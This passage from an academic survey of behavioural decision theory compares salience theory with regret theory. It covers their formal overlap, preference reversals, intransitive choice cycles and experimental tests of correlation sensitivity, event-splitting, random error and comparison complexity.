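2. Diminishing sensitivity: if x and y are both gains, adding the same amount to each makes the gap between them less salient. The difference between £4 and £8 is more striking than the difference between £104 and £108.
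3. Reflection: if one pair of gains is more salient than another, the same is true of the corresponding pairs of losses.

Their usual example is

σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. The numerator measures the gap, and the denominator shrinks its salience as the payoffs move away from zero. With θ = 0.1, the gap between £18 and £8 has a salience of 0.38, while the smaller gap between £8 and nothing has a salience of 0.99.

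Salience then changes the weight of each state. In the smooth version of the theory, the local thinker finds A at least as good as B exactly when

p₁δ^(−σ(a₁, b₁))[v(a₁) − v(b₁)] + … + pₙδ^(−σ(aₙ, bₙ))[v(aₙ) − v(bₙ)] ≥ 0.

Here v is an ordinary value function for money, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the decision maker spreads her attention. At δ = 1, every multiplier equals 1, so she maximizes expected utility. At δ = 0.6, a state with no contrast has a multiplier of 1, and a state with a salience of 1 has a multiplier of 1.67.

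### The cycle again

With v linear, δ = 0.6 and θ = 0.1, the rule produces a cycle among the long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum. When the local thinker compares the likely bet with the long shot, the likely bet pays £10 less on tickets 1–30, and this difference has a multiplier of 1.22. On tickets 31–60 it pays only £8 more, but the multiplier is 1.66. The table gives each block's contribution, multiplied by the block's probability.

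| Comparison | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet over long shot | −3.65 | +3.97 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Long shot over sure sum | +5.62 | −2.13 | −2.83 | +0.66 |
| Sure sum over likely bet | −1.29 | −1.29 | +2.83 | +0.25 |

The cycle runs in the same direction as under regret theory but arises differently. With δ = 1, this person would rank the options by their average payoffs, with the long shot first and the sure sum last. Salience reverses two of her three pairwise choices. She chooses the likely bet over the long shot because of the tickets on which the likely bet pays £8 and the long shot pays nothing. She chooses the sure sum over the likely bet because the contrast between £4.30 and nothing is starker than that between £8 and £4.30.

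She finds the long shot exactly as good as a certain £4.67 and the likely bet exactly as good as a certain £4.14, so a cycle can explain the common preference reversal here too. Correlation also matters as before. If the long shot's £18 moves to tickets 71–100, she prefers the long shot to the likely bet by 1.02. However, Loewenfeld and Zheng found that people's aggregate choices respond to correlation in the opposite direction from what both theories predict.

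### Pricing a gamble against nothing

Bordalo and colleagues favour an explanation of reversals that does not need a cycle. They assume that someone pricing a gamble on its own compares it with not having it, which means £0 in every state. The winning tickets then stand out, unlike the losing tickets, which pay the same as having nothing. The person's price is the gamble's average payoff, calculated with the distorted weights rescaled to add up to 1.

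For the long shot, this raises the weight on winning from 0.30 to 0.42 and gives a price of £7.49, compared with an average payoff of £5.40. For the likely bet, the weight rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and the price is £5.70, compared with an average payoff of £4.80. She overprices both bets, but the long shot more, because almost the same multiplier has a larger proportional effect on a smaller probability. When the two bets are side by side on the same tickets, she still chooses the likely bet.

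She also overprices the long shot. She asks £7.49 for it, yet she would rather have £5.40 for certain, since in a direct comparison she prefers any certain sum above £4.67. Bordalo and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in 1990, in which most reversals involved this kind of overpricing. Regret theory cannot produce it, because in that theory her price is the sum she finds as good as the bet.

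If pricing in isolation is the cause, reversals should fade when people price each bet with the other in view. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with a 31% chance of $16 and a 97% chance of $4. Subjects who chose the $4 bet priced it at $4.60 on average when they saw it alone, against $5.20 for the $16 bet. With both bets in view, the average prices were $4.30 for the $4 bet and $4.10 for the $16 bet, in line with the choice. Cox and Epstein asked subjects only which of two bets they would price higher, which made them compare the bets. Reversals were then equally common in both directions, which also fits the prediction.

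The pricing experiment is still weak evidence. Each subject priced each bet only once, so the experiment compares groups and cannot show whether any individual reversed. Subjects also gave average prices of $4.60 and $4.30 for a bet that can never pay more than $4, so at least some of them must have misunderstood the task.

### Long odds, high stakes and losses

The same mechanism explains why one person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose v is linear and a gamble has the same average payoff as a certain sum. The local thinker accepts the gamble exactly when winning is the more salient state. If winning is unlikely, the prize must be large to keep the average the same, so it stands out. At even odds, the possible gain equals the possible loss, and diminishing sensitivity makes the loss stand out.

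In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and a fixed weighting function inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones. Salience theory also gives a small probability extra weight, but only if its payoff contrasts with the alternative, so the level of the payoffs should matter too.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this with 35 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with the same average payoff, collecting at least 70 responses to each. When the choice was between a certain $20 and a 5% chance of $400 (otherwise nothing), 80% of subjects took the $20. When it was between a certain $2,100 and a gamble with a 5% chance of $2,480 (otherwise $2,080), 65% took the gamble, although the possible gain and loss relative to the certain sum, and their odds, were the same. According to the theory, a $20 loss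 is striking when it leaves nothing but barely noticeable when it leaves $2,080. Risk taking also dropped sharply once the chance of winning passed one half.

Reflection extends these predictions to losses. When the signs are reversed, a salient downside that makes someone cautious with gains becomes a salient upside that makes her take risks. A related argument applies to Tversky and Kahneman's well-known problem about an epidemic that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. When the results are described in lives saved, the possibility of saving nobody stands out, and people choose the certain programme. They gamble when the results are described in deaths, where the possibility that nobody dies stands out.

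### Ranking the states

For most of their results, Bordalo and colleagues use a simpler, rank-based rule. The local thinker ranks the states by salience, then multiplies the probability of the most salient state by δ, the next by δ², and so on, with tied states sharing a rank. Only the order of the states matters, so ordering and diminishing sensitivity are often enough to derive a prediction without choosing a formula for σ.

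In their version of the Allais paradox, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The state in which the gamble pays nothing is the most salient for every allowed σ. With v linear, the local thinker takes the certain sum if 0.01 × 2,400 exceeds δ × 0.33 × 100, that is, if δ is below 0.73. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. If the gambles depend on separate draws, the most salient state is the one in which the second gamble pays $2,500 and the first pays nothing, and she chooses the second whatever δ is. As in regret theory, the paradox should disappear when one draw settles both gambles, and about 80% of subjects did then choose the same way in both problems.

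The rank-based rule also gives a simple condition for reversals. If the P bet offers half the dollar bet's prize with twice the probability, and the draws are separate, the local thinker chooses the P bet when its chance of winning is at least 2/(2 + δ). That is 0.74 at δ = 0.7, the value that Bordalo and colleagues use as a rough fit to their data, and the P bets in reversal experiments typically win more than three-quarters of the time. The likely bet wins less often. With separate draws, she would choose the long shot, by 0.21, even under the smooth rule used in the table, so she would not reverse on this pair.

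Ranking loses information, with awkward results. The long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum form a cycle under the rank-based rule only if δ is between about 0.73 and 0.77. More seriously, Kontek (2016) showed in *A critical note on Salience Theory of choice under risk* that for some ranges of probabilities, no certain sum is exactly as good as the gamble.

A ticket with a 6% chance of £18 is an example, with δ = 0.6 and the same σ as before. If the alternative is a certain sum below 90p, winning is the more salient state, and the local thinker prefers the ticket. If the sum is above 90p, losing is more salient, and she prefers the money. At exactly 90p the two states are equally salient, and she prefers the ticket. She switches from the ticket to the money without being indifferent at any sum, so the ticket has no well-defined price.

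Kontek also found that the model violates monotonicity, the principle that making an option better should not make it less attractive. Suppose δ = 0.8, so that the rank-based rule favours the likely bet over the sure sum. Now let the likely bet pay 1p instead of nothing on tickets 61–80. The losing tickets, which shared the top rank, now occupy the top two ranks, so the winning tickets fall from second to third. This makes her switch to the sure sum, even though the likely bet has improved.

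Bordalo and colleagues noticed that states with nearly equal salience could receive very different weights. They kept the rank-based rule for convenience, argued that none of their results depended on the jumps, and offered the smooth rule as a remedy. Under the smooth rule, a slightly better payoff always raises an option's margin slightly, so neither problem arises. Only this version can be compared cleanly with regret theory, because each weight depends only on the two payoffs in that state, whereas a rank also depends on every other state.

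### One theory inside another

Herweg and Müller proved that the smooth version of salience theory is a special case of generalized regret theory, the form with Ψ(x, y). Write w(x, y) for the multiplier, which can be any positive function that increases with salience, and define

Ψ(x, y) = w(x, y)[v(x) − v(y)].

Exchanging x and y leaves the multiplier alone and reverses the sign of the difference, so Ψ is skew-symmetric. The important step is to show that it satisfies the convexity condition, under which a large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up. Take x > y > z and split the large gap at y:

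w(x, z)[v(x) − v(z)] = w(x, z)[v(x) − v(y)] + w(x, z)[v(y) − v(z)].

By ordering, the gap from z to x is more salient than either of its parts, so w(x, z) is larger than both w(x, y) and w(y, z). Replacing w(x, z) on the right-hand side with these smaller multipliers reduces that side to Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). Ψ(x, z) is therefore larger than this sum, which is the convexity condition. The proof that regret allows cycles in only one direction uses only this condition, so it also applies to salience. The three margins in the table add up to 1.23, and for options arranged like these, no choice of v or δ < 1 could make all three negative.

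Herweg and Müller also proved that the original regret theory of 1982, with its functions C and Q, is a special case of salience theory. They let v(x) be C(x) − C(0), let salience be the size of the gap d between the two choiceless utilities, and set the multiplier to Q(d)/d. Multiplying that by the difference in v gives back Q(C(x) − C(y)). Salience theory requires the multiplier to increase with salience. It does when Q is convex, because Q(d)/d is the slope of the line from the origin to the graph of Q at d, and that slope rises with d. For the regret-averse chooser with Q(d) = d^1.5, the multiplier is the square root of d. The predicted choices are the same whether she is described as dreading large regrets or as paying too much attention to large gaps.

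The construction weakens one of Bordalo and colleagues' arguments for their theory. They objected that regret theory has no diminishing sensitivity because it depends only on differences in payoffs. But the 1982 theory depends on differences in choiceless utility. If C is concave for gains and convex for losses, a £10 difference in payoffs makes a smaller difference in utility as the payoffs grow in absolute value, and the corresponding salience function has diminishing sensitivity.

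The converse is false, because some people who follow salience theory do not fit the 1982 theory. To show this, Herweg and Müller use the function σ from the example above with v linear, and suppose that some C and Q reproduce the resulting choices. When x is a gain and y a loss, |x| + |y| is the distance between them, so the salience of the pair depends only on that distance. Shifting both payoffs up by the same small amount leaves their salience unchanged, provided that y stays below zero. Hence C must rise by the same amount at x as at y, and since this holds for every gain x, C must be a straight line for gains. When both payoffs are gains, however, shifting them up lowers their salience, which requires C to flatten out, so no function C can meet both requirements.

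Generalized regret theory is even broader relative to salience theory if v has the usual shape, concave for gains and convex for losses. Salience theory then implies that a given gap between two gains always matters less at higher payoffs, which generalized regret theory does not require.

Songyu He's *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty* (2024) defines the overlap more precisely for payoffs of zero or more. Apart from expected utility, a person's preferences fit both salience theory and the 1982 theory exactly when C is concave, Q(d)/d increases with d, and Q(d)/d does not approach zero as d approaches zero. The last condition excludes Q(d) = d^1.5. Herweg and Müller allow this function because they let the multiplier be zero where there is no contrast.

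Multipliers should stay above zero, because otherwise choices may not reveal which part of the formula is attention and which is value. For example, one person might value money linearly and have the multiplier |√x − √y|, while another might value money by its square root and have the multiplier |x − y|. The two formulas are algebraically identical, so the two people always choose alike.

He also states an axiom that distinguishes the theories by the choices they predict. Under the 1982 theory, swapping one option's payoffs between two equally likely states never changes a choice. Because Q is increasing and odd, the gain in one state outweighs the loss in the other exactly when the gain is larger, and this depends only on each option's total choiceless utility. Under salience theory, the swap can change the choice. Suppose one option pays £18 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other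 pays £5 on heads and £10.50 on tails. The local thinker with δ = 0.6 prefers the second option by 0.04. If the second option's payoffs are swapped, she prefers the first by 0.16.

### Preferences over paired payoffs

In *Correlation Made Simple* (2022), Lanzani gives a set of axioms for all preferences that are sensitive to correlation, which shows what someone must give up to choose in these ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe each gamble separately by its own odds, which leaves out how the payoffs of two gambles are correlated. Lanzani starts instead from joint distributions. A joint distribution p gives the probability of every pair (x, y), where x is what the first option pays and y is what the second pays. A person's preferences are a set P of joint distributions, and p belongs to P when she finds the first option at least as good as the second.

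Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, an early presentation of the work, gives the core of the system:

1. Completeness: for any p, either p or its mirror image, in which the two options change places, belongs to P.
2. Independence: if she weakly prefers the first option in p and strictly prefers it in q, then she strictly prefers it in any mixture of p and q.
3. Continuity: if she strictly prefers the first option in p but not even weakly in q, then some mixtures of the two keep the strict preference and others destroy it.

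Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a skew-symmetric function φ such that p belongs to P exactly when the sum of p(x, y)φ(x, y) over all pairs is at least zero. The function φ has the same role as Ψ in generalized regret theory. According to He's restatement, the published version adds a monotonicity axiom and a second continuity axiom, which make φ continuous and ensure that more money is better.

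Completeness, independence and continuity all have counterparts among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Only transitivity is missing, and Lanzani concludes that a theory must relax this axiom to allow for correlation.

This is compatible with the Allais paradox, which is usually presented as a failure of independence. Lanzani mixes whole comparisons, so that one coin toss decides which pair of payoffs both options face. Regret-averse people and smooth local thinkers obey independence in that form. They may violate it when each gamble has its own draw, because mixing then creates new pairs of payoffs. Chew and Zhang think that even this weaker form of independence is too strong and does not fit behaviour in the Allais problem with a shared draw. They propose a looser axiom and a version of the theory that does not assume completeness.

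Lanzani also translates the properties of σ into preferences. Ordering becomes a preference between two options like these:

| | Tickets 1–25 | Tickets 26–50 | Tickets 51–75 | Tickets 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | £18 | £8 | £0 | £4.30 |
| Second option | £0 | £4.30 | £8 | £18 |

Both options offer the same four prizes with the same odds, so expected utility theory requires indifference. But the first option pays more where the gap between payoffs is widest and where it is narrowest, while the second pays more at the two intermediate gaps. Anyone who focuses on the widest gap prefers the first option, and the local thinker with δ = 0.6 prefers it by 0.56.

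When v is linear, diminishing sensitivity amounts to preferences such as choosing £8 on heads and £10 on tails over nothing on heads and £18 on tails. An expected utility maximizer has all preferences of this kind exactly when she is averse to risk over gains. Ordering, not diminishing sensitivity, therefore makes salience theory incompatible with expected utility. Lanzani finds that ordering also distinguishes salience theory from prospect theory.

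### A distortion or a motive

The formulas are so similar that, in Lanzani's view, choices alone barely distinguish salience theory from regret theory, but the two theories explain those choices differently. In regret theory, a person perceives the odds correctly and cares about regret as well as money. In salience theory, a local thinker cares only about what v measures but misjudges how much each state should count. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that δ may reflect cognitive load or intelligence. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021) describes the process as bottom-up attention, which striking features of a situation attract regardless of the person's goals. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a 2023 conference paper, describes the disagreement as being about whether someone who violates transitivity has misperceived the probabilities or expressed a true preference.

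Regret theory and salience theory treat equivalent gambles differently. Suppose one gamble pays the number shown on a die, and another pays one more than that number, except that a six pays 1. The rule favours the first gamble, because the contrast between 6 and 1 outweighs five contrasts of a single unit. Loomes and Sugden would accept this preference as reasonable, since the two gambles expose the chooser to different regrets. Bordalo and colleagues say that the local thinker would see, after a moment's thought, that the gambles are the same, and they assume that she discards one of them before she compares payoffs.

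That assumption helps her only when the options are exact duplicates. X and Y, the earlier pair, each offer equal odds of £18, £8 and nothing. If each of Y's payoffs rises by 50p, they are no longer duplicates, but she still prefers X, by 0.46, which is plainly an error on this theory.

How to help her also depends on the interpretation. The local thinker gives up 60p on average when she picks the likely bet over the long shot, and with v linear she gets nothing in return. An adviser who got her to pay equal attention to every ticket would bring her closer to what she wants. The same advice would not help someone who chose the likely bet to avoid regret, because she already had the odds right.

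Lanzani proposes using neural evidence to distinguish salience theory from regret theory. Hiding the rejected gamble's outcome might also help. This should weaken the effect of regret but leave the local thinker's choices unchanged, because the contrast between payoffs draws her attention when she reads them, before either gamble is resolved.

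## Experiments on whether people compare outcomes state by state

Regret theory and salience theory both predict correlation sensitivity, and both allow cycles in only one direction among options arranged like the long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum. Experiments on either prediction therefore test both theories. Early results mostly supported them, but later work traced much of that support to how the gambles were laid out on the page and to random error.

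### Cycles in choices alone

In their 1991 experiment, Loomes and colleagues looked for cycles without asking anyone to name a price, so neither pricing mistakes nor the payment procedure for prices could explain any cycles they found. Each of 200 subjects answered 20 questions, 15 of which came from five sets of three options. One set was the long shot, the likely bet and a sure £4. Subjects picked a sealed envelope containing a numbered ticket, made their choices, rolled a die to select the question that would count, and then opened the envelope. They could read all the questions before answering and change their answers later.

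Of the 100 subjects who saw that set, 16 made the predicted cycle, choosing the likely bet over the long shot, the long shot over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the likely bet. Two made the opposite cycle. The predicted cycle was more common in all ten sets of options, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Across the experiment, 98 subjects cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both and 72 in neither.

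The design also dealt with Holt's suggestion that subjects treat a whole session as one large gamble. A subject who makes either the predicted cycle or the opposite one has a one-in-twenty chance of playing each of the three options, and her choices in the other 17 questions make up the rest of the gamble. If subjects had transitive preferences over these large gambles, they would have no reason to favour one cycle over the other.

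### Event-splitting

Other experiments tested correlation sensitivity directly by rearranging payoffs across states. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) lists several from 1987 and 1988 that seemed to support regret theory. In 1993, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, who had both worked on the cycle experiment, found a flaw in this evidence. When experimenters rearranged the payoffs, they had usually also changed the number of columns in the table.

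One of Starmer and Sugden's own pairs shows why this matters. The riskier gamble gives a 45% chance of £11, and the safer one a 55% chance of £7. If the two never win together, a table of the payoffs needs only two columns:

| | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | £11 | £0 |
| Safer gamble | £0 | £7 |

If they win together as often as possible, it needs three:

| | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
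| Riskier gamble | £11 | £0 | £0 |
| Safer gamble | £7 | £7 | £0 |

Regret theory predicts that the riskier gamble will be more popular in the first table, where its £11 is paired with nothing. But the second table also shows the £7 twice. People tend to give an outcome more weight when it fills two columns than one column with the same total probability, which is known as event-splitting. This makes the safer gamble more attractive in the second table, so it produces the same shift that regret theory predicts. When Starmer and Sugden kept the columns constant, the apparent effect of correlation shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although they still saw "a clear tendency" towards it.

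Their result doesn't show that people ignore correlation. Loewenfeld points out that a test of this kind can miss sensitivity to correlation if people have a strong enough preference between the gambles for other reasons. The regret-averse chooser from the earlier examples, with C(x) = x^0.8 and Q(d) = d^1.5, prefers the riskier gamble by 2.31 in the first table and by 0.30 in the second. She makes the same choice both times, even though correlation greatly affects the strength of her preference.

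The same flaw reappeared in research on salience theory. Bordalo and colleagues had reported that the Allais paradox largely disappears when one draw settles both gambles. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested this on 296 students in Beijing. In one version, the riskier gamble gave a 33% chance of 125 units of experimental money and the safer one a 34% chance of 120. With a shared draw, a table needs three columns and shows the 125 once. With separate draws it needs four, and shows the 125 twice. For about half of the students, the experimenters avoided this difference by always using five columns with the same probabilities:

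| | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer gamble, shared draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer gamble, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Only the position of one 120 changes. According to salience theory, this should make the riskier gamble more attractive, because its 125 is now paired with zero in the second column. The share of people choosing it rose by 11 percentage points for this pair, but the changes for two other pairs were −1 and −14 points, and the average over all three was close to zero. Also changing the number of columns had a large and consistent effect, adding 34 points on average. Under either theory, only the change in position should affect choices.

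The students also chose between gambles with the same average payoff and variance, one with a small chance of an unusually good result and the other with a small chance of an unusually bad one. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had earlier found that people chose the first kind more often when the two gambles' payoffs moved in opposite directions, as salience theory predicts. Loewenfeld and Zheng found no such effect with constant columns, and the opposite effect when the columns varied. Two other teams, one of them Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, reproduced the original result with varying columns. None of the three teams found the predicted effect once they controlled for event-splitting. The conflicting results with varying columns suggest that choices between these gambles are noisy or depend on small details of the design.

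### Cycles from random error

Event-splitting is less of a problem for experiments on cycles, but random error is a serious one. People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so some will produce a cycle by mistake. Loomes and colleagues expected such mistakes to produce both cycles equally often. This is true of someone who is indifferent among the three options, but not necessarily of someone with a definite ranking.

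In the set with the £18 gamble, the most common ranking, which 42 of the 100 subjects' choices matched, put the sure sum first, the likely bet second and the long shot last. Someone with this ranking makes the predicted cycle if she errs only once, by choosing the long shot over the sure sum, but she must err twice to make the opposite cycle. If she has a 20% chance of error in each choice, she makes the predicted cycle 12.8% of the time and the opposite cycle 3.2% of the time. The imbalance grows if the long shot and the sure sum are harder to compare than the other pairs. If she errs 25% of the time on that pair and 10% of the time on the others, the figures are 20% and less than 1%.

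Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the cycle experiments in 1993 and found that a model with transitive preferences and random errors could account for the choices. Their study is part of a long dispute that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, review. Another objection, due to Regenwetter and colleagues, does not even require mistakes. A person's ranking may change from one moment to the next. Suppose she is equally likely to have any of these rankings:

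1. sure sum, likely bet, long shot;
2. likely bet, long shot, sure sum;
3. long shot, sure sum, likely bet.

She then chooses the likely bet over the long shot, the long shot over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the likely bet, each two times in three. Her more frequent choices form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive at every moment. Changing rankings can explain such a cycle as long as the three frequencies add up to no more than 2, and here they add up to exactly 2.

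The direction of cycles also varies more than the 1991 results suggest. Brett Day and Graham Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found that either direction can predominate within the same sample, depending on the gambles. When the options are arranged in the usual way, regret aversion can explain cycles in only one direction.

### A test fitted to each person

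A defender of regret theory might reply that experimenters have been using the wrong gambles. People differ in how they value money and how strongly they feel regret, so gambles that make one person's choices cycle may not do so for another. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013) addressed this by first measuring both in each of 54 students, then building gambles for which regret theory predicted that student's choices would cycle.

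The first step was to find sums of money that were equally spaced in utility. A student compared a one-third chance of €20, with €16 otherwise, to a one-third chance of some larger sum, with €11 otherwise. The larger sum that made the two gambles equally good then replaced the €20 in the next comparison. Since every increase made up for the same drop from €16 to €11, all the increases were equal in utility. The average sums were about €20, €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90.

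They then measured how the influence of a gap grows with its size. For 35 of the 50 students left in this part of the analysis, the curve was convex, as regret theory requires. With the average sums, one of the resulting sets looks like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €75 | €75 | €45 |
| B | €45 | €90 | €60 |
| C | €60 | €60 | €75 |

All three states are equally likely. A is two steps better than B in state 1 and one step worse in each of the other two. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A, except that the two-step advantage is in a different state each time. Anyone who gives one two-step advantage more weight than two one-step disadvantages should therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

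Few students made cyclical choices: across 14 such sets, the share who cycled in either direction ranged from 6% to 19%, compared with the 25% expected if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin. Fifteen students cycled only in the predicted direction, 12 only in the opposite direction and 6 in both, while 18 never cycled. Even among the ten students whose measured curves clearly departed from a straight line, nobody made more than three cycles. After allowing for error, Baillon and colleagues could not reject transitivity.

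A weakness of the method is that each answer sets the payoffs in later questions, so a shrewd student might exaggerate to get better payoffs. To check for this, Baillon and colleagues repeated the first measurement, because students could not have had this incentive when they first answered it. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

A more serious problem for regret theory is that the convex curves may not reflect regret. Someone who overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, as in prospect theory, would give much the same answers. When Baillon and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the same measurements, it predicted 55.9% of the later choices correctly, compared with 49.6% for the regret model, which was no better than chance. Even prospect theory predicted poorly, though many of these choices were close by design.

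### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to distinguish genuine cycles from those caused by noise. People decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so a quick choice is evidence of a strong preference at that moment, and a slow choice is evidence of near indifference.

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between A and B. Each time, she leans towards one of them with some strength, and her leanings average out to her true preference. Stronger leanings produce faster choices. If she chooses A more often than B within every time limit, then leanings towards A of any given strength or more must be more frequent than equally strong leanings towards B, so the average must favour A. This holds even if the variation in her leanings is skewed, in which case the option she chooses more often need not be the one she prefers.

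Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older datasets in which people had faced the same choices between gambles many times. In many comparisons, the response times were not clear enough to reveal a preference. When the method revealed every preference in a possible cycle, those preferences were intransitive in 19% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Unstable preferences and random error cannot explain these cases, provided that the noise averages to zero and that people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

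In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get the large prize back. The long shot, the likely bet and the sure sum form a cycle in the same direction. Someone who gives several small differences in probability less weight than one large difference could behave the same way, so this pattern does not show that people were comparing payoffs within states. The response times are good evidence that intransitive preferences exist, but much weaker evidence about why they exist.

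### Two gambles with the same odds

A sharper test of state-by-state comparison gives people no other reason to prefer one option. X and Y, from the discussion of regret theory, offer the same prizes with the same odds. Both theories predict a preference for X because of the one state in which it pays £18 more than Y. Someone who ignores the correlation between the payoffs has no preference and should pick each about half the time.

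In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) used choices of this form and found the opposite preference. Their experiments had 901 participants in China, not counting people who failed an attention check. According to Loewenfeld's thesis, which gives the results in detail, people chose the option corresponding to X 48% of the time in the laboratory, and 45% and 39% of the time in two online experiments. The laboratory figure is barely distinguishable from one half, but the online figures are clearly lower. The gambles always had equally likely states with no repeated columns, so event-splitting could not have caused the result.

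In the second online experiment, some people were willing to give up money to follow this preference. Loewenfeld and Zheng added a bonus of between 2% and 18% of the average payoff to every outcome of one option, which made it plainly better. People still rejected the better option 27% of the time when it resembled X, compared with 15% when it resembled Y.

A statistical analysis sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, with 49% of participants, ignored correlation and almost always took the bonus. Another 17% strongly preferred options like Y, often even without the bonus, and 21% leaned slightly that way. The remaining 13% seemed to choose at random. None of the four groups behaved as regret theory and salience theory predict. When the researchers allowed for seven groups, one did, but it contained only 1.4% of participants. These percentages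 combine several ways of presenting the gambles. With the ordinary presentation, 34% of participants were in the group that ignored correlation.

One explanation is that this minority prefers whichever option is more likely to pay the larger amount. Y pays more than X in two of the three states. With six states, one option can pay a little more in five while the other pays much more in the sixth, as in the two die gambles described earlier. Loewenfeld found a large effect with a choice of this kind among 144 participants in Toulouse. Eighty-seven per cent chose the plainly better gamble when it also paid more in most states, but only 59% did when it paid less in most.

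People may instead respond to the size of each gap, but with diminishing sensitivity, so that two small gaps outweigh one large gap. The choice between X and Y cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Loewenfeld and Zheng designed another experiment to do so and registered it in 2024 as *Correlation sensitivity*.

They also examined whether people compare payoffs deliberately. In one version, both gambles paid the same amount in every state, but the table placed different payoffs in the same column, so any preference had to come from the layout. In another, the payoffs matched within each column but differed within states, so participants had to look across columns to see what the gambles would pay together. Participants chose the option like X 46% of the time in the first version and 43% in the second, so both the layout and the real correlation seem to matter. The group with a strong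 preference for options like Y made up 9% of participants in the first version and 22% in the second, which suggests that some people deliberately compare payoffs state by state.

Immediate feedback on each choice made almost no difference in the laboratory, where 47.8% chose the option like X with it and 48.4% without it. Regret might be expected to have more influence when people know they will see each result immediately, so this is evidence against a role for regret. The evidence is weak, though, because everyone eventually learned the outcome of the choice that determined their payment.

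### Evidence for salience theory

Some studies are more favourable to salience theory. In *Risk and Rationality*, Adrian Bruhin, Maha Manai and Luís Santos-Pinto gave 283 subjects choices that could produce the Allais paradox, and varied the correlation between the gambles. Prospect theory best fitted the subjects as a whole, and statistical tests rejected both salience theory and expected utility. But when the researchers allowed different subjects to follow different theories, salience theory fitted best for 34%, prospect theory for 38% and expected utility for 28%. The salience group also made significantly more preference reversals in a separate set of choices that had not been used to classify the subjects.

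That last result is the best evidence that the groups reflect a real difference between people, but it does not establish that they differ in their sensitivity to correlation. According to Loewenfeld and Zheng, when the correlation changed, the experiment's displays also changed how often a payoff appeared, and some people in the salience group may have been responding to that. The analysis also sorted everyone into one of three groups, one for each theory, including anyone who just preferred options like Y or tended to overweight repeated columns.

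He tested the axioms of both theories separately with 800 online participants. He tested regret theory by varying the payoffs while keeping the probabilities of the states fixed, and salience theory by varying the probabilities while keeping the payoffs fixed. The average results supported both theories, but individual answers violated the main hypotheses at rates between 39% and 72%. A minority who respond strongly can move the average in the predicted direction, so both theories could still be wrong about many of the participants.

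### The difficulty of comparing gambles

If state-by-state comparison doesn't explain most preference reversals, the difficulty of comparing options might. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang propose that people have stable preferences but make more mistakes when options are hard to compare. A comparison is easy if one option is at least nearly as good as the other in every respect, and hard if each has large advantages that almost cancel out.

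One measure of how easy two gambles are to compare matches their outcomes from best to worst, regardless of the states in which they occur. It divides the difference in the gambles' average utility by the total of the utility gaps between matched outcomes. The result is 1 when one gamble is at least as good in every matched pair, and 0 when the advantages exactly cancel.

The three options in the running example are all hard to compare by this measure. If utility is proportional to money, the long shot's advantage over the likely bet is £10 on the best 30% of outcomes, or £3 on average. The likely bet's advantage is £8 on the next 30%, or £2.40 on average. The net difference is 60p out of a total of £5.40, a ratio of 0.11. Against the sure sum of £4.30, the same calculation gives 0.15 for the long shot (£1.10 out of £7.12) and 0.13 for the likely bet (50p out of £3.94). With the sure sum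 of £4 used in the 1991 experiment, both ratios are 0.20. Experiments on cycles have therefore used comparisons in which people should make many mistakes.

The theory also explains why pricing mistakes should favour the long shot. Someone who finds a gamble hard to value may settle on a price near the middle of the possible range. The middle is £9 for the long shot, well above its average payoff of £5.40, and £4 for the likely bet, below its average payoff of £4.80. Uncertainty therefore raises the price of the long shot and lowers that of the likely bet, even if the person's underlying preferences are transitive.

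This suggests asking people to value a gamble in probabilities instead of money, by naming the chance of winning a fixed prize that they find as good as the gamble. The long shot is then easy to value, because a 30% chance of £18 is very similar to a 27% chance of £20. The likely bet is harder to value, because its prize is much smaller than £20. Shubatt and Yang found that the usual reversals vanish when people value gambles in probabilities. This is hard to explain if the reversals come from a stable cycle in people's preferences, but it fits the view that they occur because gambles are hard to value in money.

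Difficulty cannot explain all of the results. X and Y have identical outcomes when ranked from best to worst, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either and does not explain why a minority favour Y. The response-time evidence also suggests that some cycles are not just mistakes.

### What the results support

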